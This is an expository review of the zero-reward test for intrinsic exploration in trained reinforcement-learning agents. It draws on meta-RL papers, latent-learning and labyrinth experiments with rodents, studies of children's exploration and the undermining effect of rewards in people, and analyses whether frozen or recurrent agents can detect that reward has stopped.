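# Zero reward at test time as a probe for intrinsic exploration in trained reinforcement-learning agents

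## What is the zero-reward test, and what would count as a drive to explore?

In the zero-reward test, an experimenter takes a trained reinforcement-learning agent, fixes the reward at zero, and measures whether the agent keeps exploring. Continued exploration sometimes shows that the agent explores for the sake of exploring, regardless of reward, but often it doesn't. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the result is that researchers use the word "intrinsic" for at least three different things.

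### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy maps what it observes to an action, usually by giving each action a probability. Steps are grouped into episodes, and the environment resets after each episode. Training aims for a high return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

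For example, an agent might be placed in a building with six rooms around a central hall. One room contains a goal that the agent cannot see until it opens the door. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the numbers that determine its choices) to make actions that led to reward more likely. The experimenter normally turns this algorithm off for a test, so the weights no longer change. The trained rule for choosing actions is then called a frozen policy. It still responds to what happens because its observations differ from step to step.

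Suppose the agent has found a reward in room 2, in a version of the building where several rooms might contain one. It can exploit what it knows by returning to room 2, or explore by trying room 5, which might hold a larger reward. An agent that sees little of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps investigating unfamiliar parts gives up reward it could have had now (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). A greedy agent is at one extreme of this trade-off, since it always takes the action it currently estimates will bring the most reward and gives no value to information.

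It is harder to define what makes an action exploratory. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) defines exploration as choosing actions in order to learn how the environment behaves or what it rewards. An observer can see an agent open doors but can't see its aim, so this definition is hard to apply. Some exploration also has no aim. Amin and colleagues call a method directed if it steers the agent toward places it has seldom visited or expects to learn from, and undirected if it only randomises the agent's actions. A policy that takes a random action one time in ten will keep wandering into new rooms for as long as it runs, without aiming to learn anything.

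The reward of 1 for reaching the goal is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from the environment or task. Designers often add an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for entering a rarely visited room or for seeing something the agent's internal model failed to predict. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes training the agent on a weighted sum of the two as a common approach. Other designs train the agent on the intrinsic reward alone.

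The term "intrinsic reward" isn't used consistently, though. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic when it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. Read literally, this definition would include a rule such as "one point whenever the camera sees red", which has nothing to do with curiosity. For exploration, the relevant usage is the narrower one, with novelty and surprise as the standard cases.

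### Exploring in order to earn

If the goal were always in room 2, the agent could learn one route and never search again. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) deals with the case where the goal's location varies. The designer trains an agent on many buildings, each with its goal in a different room, so that it learns to adapt to a new building using its memory, without changing its weights. To adapt, the agent has to find out what is rewarded in the current building, so its observations include its previous action and the last reward it received (the reward input), as Beck and colleagues explain.

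*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) includes a version of the hidden-goal search. An agent started in the corner of a small grid, with the goal somewhere in a marked area, and had six episodes of 15 steps during which the goal stayed put. The paper compared the trained agent with a Bayes-optimal one, which makes the best possible use of the probabilities at each step. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps the cells that might still hold the goal, finds it, and from the second episode on performs as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. The trained agent matched this performance by the third episode. The Bayes-optimal agent needed no reward for novelty, because it reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as" doing so raises expected return.

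Instrumental exploration is exploration done because what the agent learns may lead to more extrinsic reward. Rentschler and Roberts illustrate it with a child playing repeated rounds of hide-and-seek. Even without curiosity, the seeker has a reason to check unfamiliar spots, because knowing them will help her tag more friends in later rounds.

Instrumental exploration has a precise measure. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information as the difference that an agent's history makes to the best return it can expect from where it stands:

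value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

Here s is the physical situation, h is everything the agent has observed, h₀ is the empty history it starts with, and V\* is the expected return of an agent that acts optimally given the information it has.

Suppose all rooms in the six-room building are equally likely to hold the goal, and each wrong door delays the reward by one step and so multiplies it by 0.9. Before the agent opens any door, its expected return from the hall is the average of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on over six terms, or about 0.78. If it opens one door, finds nothing, and returns to the hall, five rooms remain and the expected return rises to about 0.82. What the agent learned in the empty room was therefore worth about 0.04, even though the room gave zero reward.

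If the hall contains a television that changes channels at random, watching it adds to the agent's history but provides no information about the rooms, so the value of what it observes is exactly zero. An ideal instrumental explorer would therefore walk past. An agent trained with a bonus for unpredictable observations may keep watching indefinitely. Lidayan and colleagues attribute this failure to a bonus that doesn't match the real value of what the agent learns.

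### The inference

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind the zero-reward test runs as follows.

1. The agent explored during training.
2. The experimenter has now fixed extrinsic reward at zero.
3. The agent still explores.
4. Therefore it explores for its own sake: it has an intrinsic drive to explore, a disposition to seek new experience or information even when this cannot raise extrinsic reward.

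It is an argument by elimination. If the agent explored only for the sake of reward, removing the reward should remove the exploring.

Ordinary behaviour doesn't show whether an agent explores for its own sake or to get reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the same problem in inferring people's goals. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An observer can't tell from this one choice whether the vegetables are an end or a means. The zero-reward test is meant to separate the two possibilities by removing the reward and checking whether the agent still explores. The equivalent for Alice would be telling her that vegetables no longer did her any good, then watching what she ordered.

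But Alice might go on ordering vegetables out of habit, or because she doesn't believe the news. Step 4 may fail to follow from step 3 for similar reasons. If an agent has no reward input, its observations may be the same as before. A frozen policy will then behave as it did before, so its persistence isn't evidence of what it was after. An agent that does register the zeros may still have good reason to continue, since after finding five rooms empty it may expect the reward to be in the sixth. Step 3 also requires the behaviour to be exploration, and the policy that takes one random action in ten shows that this can't be assumed.

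So the inference needs at least three premises that the experiment doesn't establish by itself: the agent could detect the change, an agent exploring only for reward would have stopped once it detected the change, and the behavior that continued was more than leftover motion.

### Three things "intrinsic" can mean

Even with those premises established, step 4 is ambiguous, because calling an agent's exploration intrinsic may be a claim about how it was trained, how it behaves after training, or what it will give up for information.

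**A bonus in the training objective.** In this sense, an agent is intrinsically motivated if its designers included an intrinsic reward in its training objective. Anyone with access to the training code can check this, so no behavioural test is needed.

It doesn't settle what the trained agent is like, however. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, the reward that the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, the reward that the agent appears to pursue in a new environment. It calls it goal misgeneralization when a capable agent pursues the wrong one. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues more broadly that, in agents trained by the common policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and that there is no general reason for the finished agent to seek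 reward as such. How far that holds for capable agents is open to dispute, and the essay offers reasoning but no experiments. A weaker claim is enough here, which is that a novelty bonus in training reinforces certain habits of action, and those habits need not amount to a lasting drive to seek novelty.

**Persistence without reward.** In this sense, exploration is intrinsic if the trained policy explores whether or not reward arrives. The zero-reward test measures this directly, but the criterion is easy to satisfy without curiosity. Amin and colleagues define reward-free exploration as the class of methods in which extrinsic reward plays no part in choosing actions, and that class includes blind random walkers as well as curiosity-driven agents.

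The most demanding meaning of a drive to explore is **valuing information that cannot earn reward**, which is also the closest to what people ordinarily mean by curiosity. The agent must seek information that has zero value in Lidayan and colleagues' sense, and ideally give something up to get it.

Animal researchers study the motive for seeking information with a cleaner task than the zero-reward test. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal picks one of two options and then waits, typically for around ten seconds, for food or nothing. One option shows immediately which outcome is coming and the other doesn't, but knowing early has no effect on the food. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it gives them a fifth as much food. They may value the information itself, or the signal that precedes food may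 become attractive by association, without any particular interest in being informed. Ajuwon and colleagues report evidence for each explanation and think both mechanisms may operate together, so even this task leaves the motive open to argument.

In the six-room building, an agent can fit one of the three meanings without fitting all of them. The agents below are constructed examples, and trained networks would be messier, but nothing about these agents is unusual.

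Suppose a designer trains an agent in a single building, with the goal always in room 2 and a bonus for entering rarely visited rooms. Early in training, the bonus leads the agent to enter every room. As the rooms become familiar, the bonus shrinks toward zero, and the agent learns to go straight to room 2 for the extrinsic reward. If the designer then freezes the policy and sets the goal's reward to zero, the agent still goes straight to room 2 and stays there. It doesn't explore, even though it was trained with an intrinsic reward.

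A different agent trains on thousands of buildings with no exploration bonus. It learns to open the doors from left to right until the reward input shows a 1. In a building with no reward, it opens all six doors and starts again at the first, so it clearly passes the zero-reward test even though nothing in its training rewarded exploration for its own sake. If the buildings also have a cupboard that contains a different picture each time but never held the goal in training, and looking inside takes one step, the agent ignores it. The agent keeps searching without reward, but it won't use a step to get information that couldn't have helped it find a goal in training.

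An agent can also be curious by the strictest of the three standards and fail the zero-reward test. Suppose the goal is in a room the agent already knows, and the reward for reaching it is randomly 1 or 0 in each episode. A card in the hall shows which it will be. Reading the card takes a step, which delays any reward, and it can't improve the agent's return because the agent has no better option than walking to the goal, whatever the card shows. An agent that reads the card anyway accepts a delay for information it can't use, which meets the strictest standard. Now suppose the experimenter permanently sets the reward to zero. After enough episodes without reward, the agent can learn nothing more from the card, so it may stop reading cards and stop moving, and thus fail the test.

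The test therefore observes whether an agent keeps exploring, but its conclusion is about whether the agent values useless information. These can differ even when the reward is permanently zero. The experimenter knows that no information can lead to reward there, but the value of information depends on the agent's expectations. The agent formed those in buildings that did contain rewards, so opening another door may well be worthwhile given what it expects.

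### Is there a line to find?

The zero-reward test assumes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in kind, so that a good enough test could tell which one is at work. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) argued that they do not, and that there are "no hard and fast features" that distinguish the two computationally.

Whether a motivation comes from inside or outside the agent does not determine whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, points out that the hunger that sends an animal looking for food is internal, yet the motivation is extrinsic because the outcome that matters comes from the environment. Singh and colleagues go further and note that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, arise in its brain.

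Singh and colleagues conclude that the rewards for exploring are as primary (rewarding from birth) as those for eating, rather than secondary (learned because exploring has led to food). They cite two kinds of evidence. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to connect exploring with food. The opportunity to explore also stays rewarding without being paired with a primary reward, whereas a learned reward stops being rewarding unless the primary reward it predicts keeps following it. This loss is an instance of extinction, the decline of a learned behaviour after the reward that maintained it stops.

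The remaining difference is in how each reward relates to evolutionary success. Singh and colleagues formalise this with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole lifetime, for instance by the amount of food eaten. They then ask which reward function, built into an agent that learns, produces the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Because lives are short and learning is imperfect, an agent that is also rewarded for steps that lead to fitness only indirectly can end up fitter than one rewarded for fitness alone, as happened in their simulations. The best reward function may reward both eating and trying things the agent hasn't tried lately, without labelling either reward extrinsic or intrinsic. The distinction is a matter of degree, since eating is more closely related to evolutionary success than exploring is. Even sex, on their account, only predicts success,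 though more directly than childhood play does.

The designer of an artificial agent can distinguish task reward from a novelty bonus, but that distinction is in the designer's records rather than in the agent. Two robots could have identical networks and training, with each receiving one point for every room it hasn't seen before. The first belongs to a surveying company, and its points represent what a client pays per mapped room. The second belongs to a lab, which added the points as a curiosity bonus. The first robot's reward is extrinsic and the second's is intrinsic, but their policies have identical weights. If both are frozen and neither has a reward input, no behavioural experiment can tell them apart.

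A plain yes to "does it explore for its own sake?" would require an ingredient inside the agent for the test to detect, and in the view of Singh and colleagues there is no such ingredient. We can answer the narrower question of whether the agent keeps exploring after a specific reward stops. The answer is an amount rather than a yes or no, such as how long the agent keeps exploring, how much it gives up to do so, or its coverage (the share of the environment's reachable states that it has visited).

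"Cannot earn reward" also needs a time span. What an agent learns by searching a room may be useless today but help it in another building tomorrow, and Ajuwon and colleagues think it likely that the seemingly useless information animals seek helps them solve problems later. Exploration that earns nothing within one episode can therefore be worthwhile over a hundred. An experimenter who reports that an agent explores without reward has to state the time span.

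## What did removing reward show in animals and people?

Psychologists removed rewards to study exploration long before anyone tried it on a trained network. They were testing Clark Hull's influential drive theory, which traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. On this theory, eating is rewarding because it reduces hunger, and an animal comes to like other things only because it has encountered them while meeting a need. An animal that explores must therefore have learned that exploring leads to food or something equally basic, and it should lose interest in exploring once that reward stops.

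Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. The phrase "intrinsically motivated" apparently first appeared in Harlow's 1950 paper on them. Singh and colleagues mention similar findings. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach one. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a commentary on Edward Deci's early experiments with paid and unpaid tasks, many psychologists concluded that exploring was itself rewarding.

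The rats on the grid are the most impressive of these cases because they accepted pain to see somewhere new. Accepting pain shows how much they wanted to get there but not why, since an unfamiliar space might contain food or a safer nest. Harlow's monkeys are harder to explain as searching for food, because a mechanical puzzle doesn't look like a place to find it, though it would help to know whether the caged monkeys had anything else to do.

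### Rats that learned a maze without food

*Tell me why* (2024), a review of memory research, describes a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik that is still a standard example of learning without reward. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found food and improved little. The third found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh, and soon ran even faster than the first group. These rats must have learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days without food, although their running times barely showed it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

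A maze without food can still contain a reward. According to *Tell me why*, the second group improved so little because getting out of the maze was only a small reward. The third group also got that reward during its ten days without food. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed persistent errors, including the claim that the latent-learning experiments prove unequivocally that animals can learn without reinforcement.

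A second problem, more important here, is that the rats had little choice. The experimenter put them in the maze, and some of Tolman's mazes had doors. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) explains that such doors stop an animal from retracing its steps. Rats showed latent learning whatever the layout. The same paper describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the arrangement of the unrewarded days significantly affected how rats learned once food appeared. For one group, each unrewarded trial ended when the rat reached the empty spot where the food would later be, so the rat could have learned that spot simply as the way out.

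Latent learning is therefore good evidence that animals learn without being rewarded with food, but only weak evidence that they seek information. The first point has held up well. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) put mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth, and their modelling suggests that the mice did much of their learning before the first reward (*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*). Even mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus learned the route, though they started later because they explored less efficiently.

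### Mice that could leave when they liked

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an open tunnel joined each mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, so the mouse could leave the maze at any time. Nobody handled the mice during the seven hours of recording. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water only at one of the dead ends. The other ten had food and water in their cages and received no reward in the maze.

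Reward made little difference to how long the mice stayed in the maze. The thirsty mice spent 47% of the night there and the unrewarded mice 44%, or about three hours. The figures for the unrewarded group cover nine of its ten mice, because the researchers excluded one that barely entered the maze.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the unrewarded mice explored for 95% of their time in the maze, but this number depends heavily on how they defined exploring. They counted a mouse as exploring whenever it was in the maze and not walking directly to the water or the exit, so the 95% includes time when mice stopped to groom or nap.

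Their measure of search efficiency is more informative. They counted how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen half of them, and defined

E = 32 / N₃₂

where N₃₂ is the number of visits needed to reach 32 different dead ends. A perfect searcher never repeats a visit and scores 1. A simulated animal that turned at random scored 0.23. The rewarded mice averaged 0.385 and the unrewarded mice 0.384, so the mice searched much better than chance, and equally well whether or not the maze had ever given them anything.

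Most of the mice's efficiency at exploring can be explained without assuming that they remembered where they had been and chose to go somewhere new. They tended to keep going forward at a junction, to alternate left and right turns, and to turn off a straight corridor when they could. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated an animal that moved at random with these tendencies and remembered only its last move, and it reached about 87% of the real animals' efficiency. The tendencies, which the researchers think may be innate, were almost identical across the mice. An agent with a few fixed turning habits could therefore score well on a test of exploration without seeking anything.

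The turning habits explain a mouse's route through the maze but not why it goes in. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself. They also suggest that the mice may be checking for new features, which would be closer to instrumental exploration, since a new feature might be water or a threat. The maze may also have attracted the mice as shelter, since mice live in tunnels and some fled into the maze when the experimenter lifted the cage lid in the morning.

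Mice were most likely to re-enter the maze right after returning to their home cage, and their rate of re-entry fell to a quarter of its initial level over the next minute. This counts against a simple version of the drive to explore, in which curiosity works like hunger and a mouse that has just explored is the least keen to explore again. Perhaps the mice had only come back to check that the exit was still there, or perhaps the cage was most boring just after the maze. The researchers propose locking mice out of the maze for several hours to see whether they then explore more, as a hungry animal eats more.

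### Should the appeal of exploring fade?

Singh and colleagues argue that if exploring were a learned reward, it would have lost its appeal by now through extinction. This argument is weaker than it seems because it requires exploring to have stopped leading to food, which an experimenter can guarantee only inside the experiment. A rat that finds its daily meal by sniffing around its home cage keeps learning that exploring leads to food.

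A learned habit of exploring could also last a long time without reward. If exploring had been rewarded only once in every fifty attempts, forty unrewarded attempts in a row would be ordinary, and the animal would have little reason to stop. To show that the appeal of exploring doesn't fade, an experimenter would have to watch for much longer than the habit could plausibly last, and the seven hours in the labyrinth may not be enough.

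Exploration can also fade for reasons other than extinction. Over the night, search efficiency dropped by about 19% in the unrewarded mice and 26% in the rewarded ones. Some decline would be expected even if exploration were intrinsically driven, because a curious animal should lose interest in a maze it knows. Testing the mice in a new maze would help separate the explanations, since a bored mouse should regain interest there, while one that had learned that exploring mazes brings nothing should keep at least some of its reluctance.

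The evidence from newborns doesn't have these problems, so it is the stronger part of the case, but it supports only a fairly limited conclusion. As Singh and colleagues explain, the debate was about whether each animal learns the motive to explore during its own life or is born with it. Nobody doubted that exploring helps animals survive. The question of learned or inborn motives has no obvious counterpart for an artificial agent that starts with random weights and gets all its habits from training. The extinction argument also assumes that the animal can still learn during the test, which an agent with a frozen policy can't do by changing its weights.

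### Children with and without a goal

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) put children aged four to five in the kind of virtual 3D maze that researchers use for artificial agents. The children steered with a simple controller. The experimenters first told them to explore freely, and then to find a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. The results are preliminary.

Without a goal, the children varied widely in how much of the maze they explored. The researchers sorted them into low, medium and high explorers, who covered about 22%, 44% and up to 71% of the maze. The high explorers later found the gummy in 66 steps on average, compared with 89 for the medium group and 95 for the low group. Exploring without a goal may have taught them the layout, much as it did Tolman's rats. But the children chose how much to explore, and those who were better with the controller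 may have explored more and also found the gummy faster. When the researchers later blocked the most direct route to the gummy, they found no relation between how much a child had explored earlier and the number of steps the child needed to reach it.

Kosoy and colleagues also compared the children's paths with depth-first search, a procedure that follows a path to its end, then backs up to the latest junction with an untried branch. They counted only places where the child had a decision to make, since everyone walks straight down a corridor. The children's choices matched the procedure 89.61% of the time without a goal and 96.04% with one. The goal may have made their search more systematic, but practice may also have helped, because the free maze always came first and the children were more familiar with the layout and the controller by the time they had a goal.

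The free condition is still a useful comparison for a zero-reward test, because it shows that a single average can hide a threefold difference between individuals. However, the children were under some outside pressure, because an adult had asked them to explore. In a second experiment, some children followed a trail of virtual apples to the goal. Early data suggest that these children explored less but, surprisingly, did no worse later when the main route was blocked. Rewards can thus reduce exploration by giving a child something else to do. An agent that explores more after its reward is removed may do so only because it no longer has a reward to pursue.

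### Paying people, then stopping

Harlow's monkeys and the unrewarded mice never had a reward in the test setting, whereas the zero-reward test removes a reward that the agent had in training. The closest human equivalent is the free-choice measure, which goes back to Deci's 1971 experiments.

1. People do an activity that they already enjoy, such as solving puzzles.
2. The experimenter rewards one group for doing it and gives the other group nothing.
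3. The reward stops. The experimenter leaves everyone alone for a while with the activity and some alternatives, such as something to read.
4. The time that each person spends on the activity serves as the measure of intrinsic motivation.

*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) describes Deci's experiment and another from the same period, in which nursery-school children drew pictures. In both, the rewarded group did less of the activity afterwards than the unrewarded group. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

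Because of this effect, testing only the rewarded group can mislead. The researchers picked these children because they were the keenest on drawing before anyone offered them a reward, but they drew less once the reward stopped. On its own, that drop would look like proof that they drew for the reward. A person can fail a zero-reward test because the reward damaged an interest they already had, and it takes a group that was never rewarded to reveal this.

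Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Promberger and Marteau compare a meta-analysis of 124 studies, which concluded that undermining is limited, with one of 128 studies, which concluded that it is pervasive. The conclusions differ largely because the two meta-analyses used different criteria for including studies and divided them differently. Nearly all the studies used simple tasks, and about half tested children while the rest tested college students. For dull tasks, rewards did no harm or even helped. Promberger and Marteau also found no undermining in studies of health-related behaviour such as quitting smoking.

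The larger meta-analysis looked separately at what people did in the free-choice period and how interested they said they were. Hensen, ten Cate and colleagues (2017), in *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?*, summarise its results by type of reward:

| Reward | Free-choice behaviour | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Increase | Increase |
| Unexpected tangible reward | No effect | No effect |
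| Tangible reward unrelated to doing the task, e.g. for taking part in the study | No effect | No effect |
| Expected tangible reward for doing or finishing the task | Decrease | Decrease |
| Expected tangible reward for reaching a set standard | Decrease | No decrease |

The effects on self-reported interest were also substantially weaker than those on time spent. If both measures captured the same motive, the effects should be closer in size. People may report their interest inaccurately, or the time they spend may depend on things other than interest.

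*Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* (Marsden, Ma and colleagues, 2014) makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Forty-three adults solved word problems in a brain scanner, about half of them for a bonus. They then had five minutes to do more problems, read an old news site, or clear the screen and wait. Twenty people spent at least half of this time on the problems, averaging 90%, while the other 23 averaged 11%. Yet these two groups rated the problems as equally interesting and enjoyable. The bonus made people more accurate while it lasted but had no detectable effect on how much of the five minutes they spent on problems.

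Some people may continue to prove to themselves that they can do it, or because they think the experimenter wants them to. They may also choose five more minutes of word problems mainly because the other options are old news and a blank screen. An agent in an empty environment similarly lacks alternatives, and its persistence is hard to interpret without knowing what else it could have done.

Habit can also keep a behaviour going after the reward stops. In a field experiment that Promberger and Marteau review, students who had been paid to go to the gym still went more often than unpaid students after the payments ended. The experimenters attributed this to habit formation. Since the payments produced the habit, it would be a mistake to count the later visits as a sign of intrinsic motivation.

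Losing a reward might also make behaviour more varied for a while. Someone whose key suddenly fails to open the door will jiggle it, turn it over and try other keys. An observer who scored variety would see a burst of exploration, although the person just wants to get in and has no special curiosity about locks. The unrewarded mice avoid this problem because they had no reward in the maze to lose, but the problem remains for a trained agent that has just lost its reward.

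Finally, people may not know that the reward has gone. In *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues, 2014), 64 adults looked for differences between pairs of pictures in three rounds. In the second round, one group earned a euro for each correct answer, another received praise and the third got only the usual feedback. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved or how much fun they reported. But everyone had to keep working in the third round, so the study tested effort rather than free choice. Before that round, the experimenters told the paid group that there would be no more money. They had considered saying nothing, which would have been more natural, but participants might then have kept expecting a payment at the end.

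## Can a trained agent tell that reward has stopped?

An experimenter can tell a person that payments have ended, but a trained agent gets no such announcement. Fixing the agent's reward at zero can affect its behaviour only if the reward is included in its observations or used by the learning algorithm that adjusts its weights. Some agents also receive an intrinsic reward, which may continue after the experimenter switches off the extrinsic one. These differences give four kinds of agent, which can overlap.

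| Agent | What changes when extrinsic reward is fixed at zero |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy without a reward input | Nothing |
| Frozen policy with memory and a reward input | What the agent observes and remembers, but not its weights |
| Agent that keeps learning | Usually its weights |
| Agent whose exploration bonus still runs | Only the extrinsic part of its reward |

### Frozen policies without a reward input

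Suppose an agent's policy is frozen and its observations don't include the reward. Beck and colleagues give the probability that such an agent produces a particular episode τ:

P(τ) = P₀(s₀) × the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and the last factor is the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so if the experimenter changes the goal's reward from 1 to 0 and nothing else, every path through the six-room building is exactly as likely as before. This is also true for an agent with memory, if the memory holds only past states and actions.

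The zero-reward test is uninformative for this agent. If its coverage is 80% with reward and 78% without, the gap is due to chance, because both numbers are samples of the same behaviour. In a simulator that can replay the same random numbers, the two runs should match step by step. If they don't, information about the reward is reaching the agent somehow.

An agent can get information about reward even without a separate reward input. A game may show the score on the screen, or an episode may end when the agent collects its reward. If an experimenter turns off the reward by removing the goal object, this also changes what the agent sees, and the test then measures the agent's response to a missing object.

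An answer in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a minimal example, in which a network with no inputs chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the network learns to choose left. If the network is then frozen and the rewards are swapped, it keeps choosing left indefinitely, but nobody would conclude from this that it has an intrinsic preference for the left lever. Similarly, a frozen policy that has learned to open every door in a building will explore whether or not reward arrives, but only because the reward cannot affect it.

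### Frozen policies that remember their rewards

A recurrent network can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen, because the activity at each step feeds into the next and can carry information forward. If the previous reward is one of the inputs, a run of zeros leaves the network in a different state from a run of ones, and the agent may act differently as a result.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a network of this kind on pairs of levers. Each lever paid out with a probability that was fixed within an episode of 100 choices and redrawn for the next. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes. The frozen network still learned which lever was better during each episode. It beat two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but not the Gittins index, which is optimal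 for this problem. When the researchers removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance.

The discussion thread extends its lever example to a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input. After the swap, this network might choose the wrong lever about five times, receive nothing, and then abruptly switch to the other lever without any further training. The number five is illustrative, since the answer doesn't report an experiment. The example also assumes that the network encountered swaps during training. A network that had only ever seen the left lever give a reward would have had no chance to learn that a run of zeros signals a swap.

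How an agent interprets a reward of zero depends on the rewards it received in training. In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) trained the same meta-RL algorithm in several environments, two of which differ in this respect. In one, a simulated robot looks for a hidden goal on a semicircle and receives 0 until it gets there. Zeros are a normal part of this search, and the agent may treat a run of them as a sign that the goal is somewhere it hasn't looked. In the other, called Rooms, the agent receives 1 for visiting a goal and −0.1 on all other steps, so it never sees a zero. If an experimenter fixed the reward input at zero in Rooms, the agent would receive a value it had never seen in training, slightly better than the usual penalty and much worse than the reward for a goal. That alone might make its behaviour strange. An input of −0.1 on every step would more faithfully signal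 to this agent that it has found nothing.

It also matters how long the agent's memory lasts, because persistence over many episodes without reward is impressive only if the memory spans them. Wang and colleagues reset the network's internal state at the start of every episode, which is reasonable when each episode is a new task. But if an experimenter ran their agent for 300 episodes without reward, its memory would never cover more than 100 zero rewards, and it would begin the last episode in the same state as the first.

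### How much do agents rely on the reward input?

Rimon and colleagues also removed the reward from the agent's observations in a version of Rooms with three rooms in a row. Each room has a goal hidden in one corner, and the agent has to visit the goals in order. Apart from the reward, it observes only its own coordinates, so only the reward shows that it has found a goal. MAMBA's return was 156.2 with the reward input and 11.5 without it. The five other algorithms they tried on this task scored between 108 and 159, so removing the input lowered the return far more than changing the algorithm did. Every step away from a goal gives a reward of -0.1, so a return above zero means the agent must still have collected some goals without the input.

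Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform effect in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and then has to work out which new task it faces. They removed the previous reward from its observations on three tasks: a simulated running robot with an unknown target speed, the same task with sparser rewards, and a search for a hidden goal. They tested each agent both offline, where it identified the task from existing recordings, and online, where it had to gather the evidence itself.

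Performance dropped on both running tasks. In the search task, removing the reward made little difference offline but substantially worsened online adaptation. Most rewards in that task are zero, but Qian and colleagues point out that the pattern of rewards over time still carries information about the task.

The ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes) show that these agents need the reward input to do well, but not that they would stop exploring without it. Both papers measured return, and an agent can lose return without exploring any less. For example, an agent could sweep all the corners in Rooms perfectly but be unable to tell when it has reached a goal. It would then score badly because it would walk past the last goal, where it could have stayed and collected a reward on every step.

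A second reason not to use these results to predict a zero-reward test is that **deleting the reward input and setting it to zero are different interventions.** In an ablation, the agent is normally trained without the input from the start, so it can learn a strategy that doesn't need it, such as checking every corner on every pass. In a zero-reward test, the agent has already learned to use the input when it is set to zero, so the ablated agent's return of 11.5 is weak evidence of how this agent would perform.

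Removing the reward input after training can have the same effect as setting it to zero, because in most networks a disconnected input and an input of zero both contribute nothing to the calculation. An experimenter who disconnects the reward from a trained agent may therefore believe that the agent no longer receives any information about reward, when it is in effect receiving a constant zero, with whatever meaning zero acquired during training.

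### Agents that keep learning

The essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning once it is deployed and only selects actions, whereas people keep learning from feedback while they act. Some artificial agents also keep learning as they act. If the experimenter leaves the learning algorithm on, rewards of zero can change the agent's weights even when reward is not one of its inputs.

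In the simplest case, the agent keeps an estimate V of what an action pays and corrects it after each trial by a fraction α of the error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

With r = 0, this becomes V ← (1 − α)V, so every unrewarded trial multiplies the estimate by the same factor. If the estimate starts at 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1, then after n unrewarded trials

Vₙ = 0.9ⁿ

This falls to about 0.35 after ten trials and about 0.01 after 44. During these trials, the agent may keep behaving as before only because it hasn't finished unlearning.

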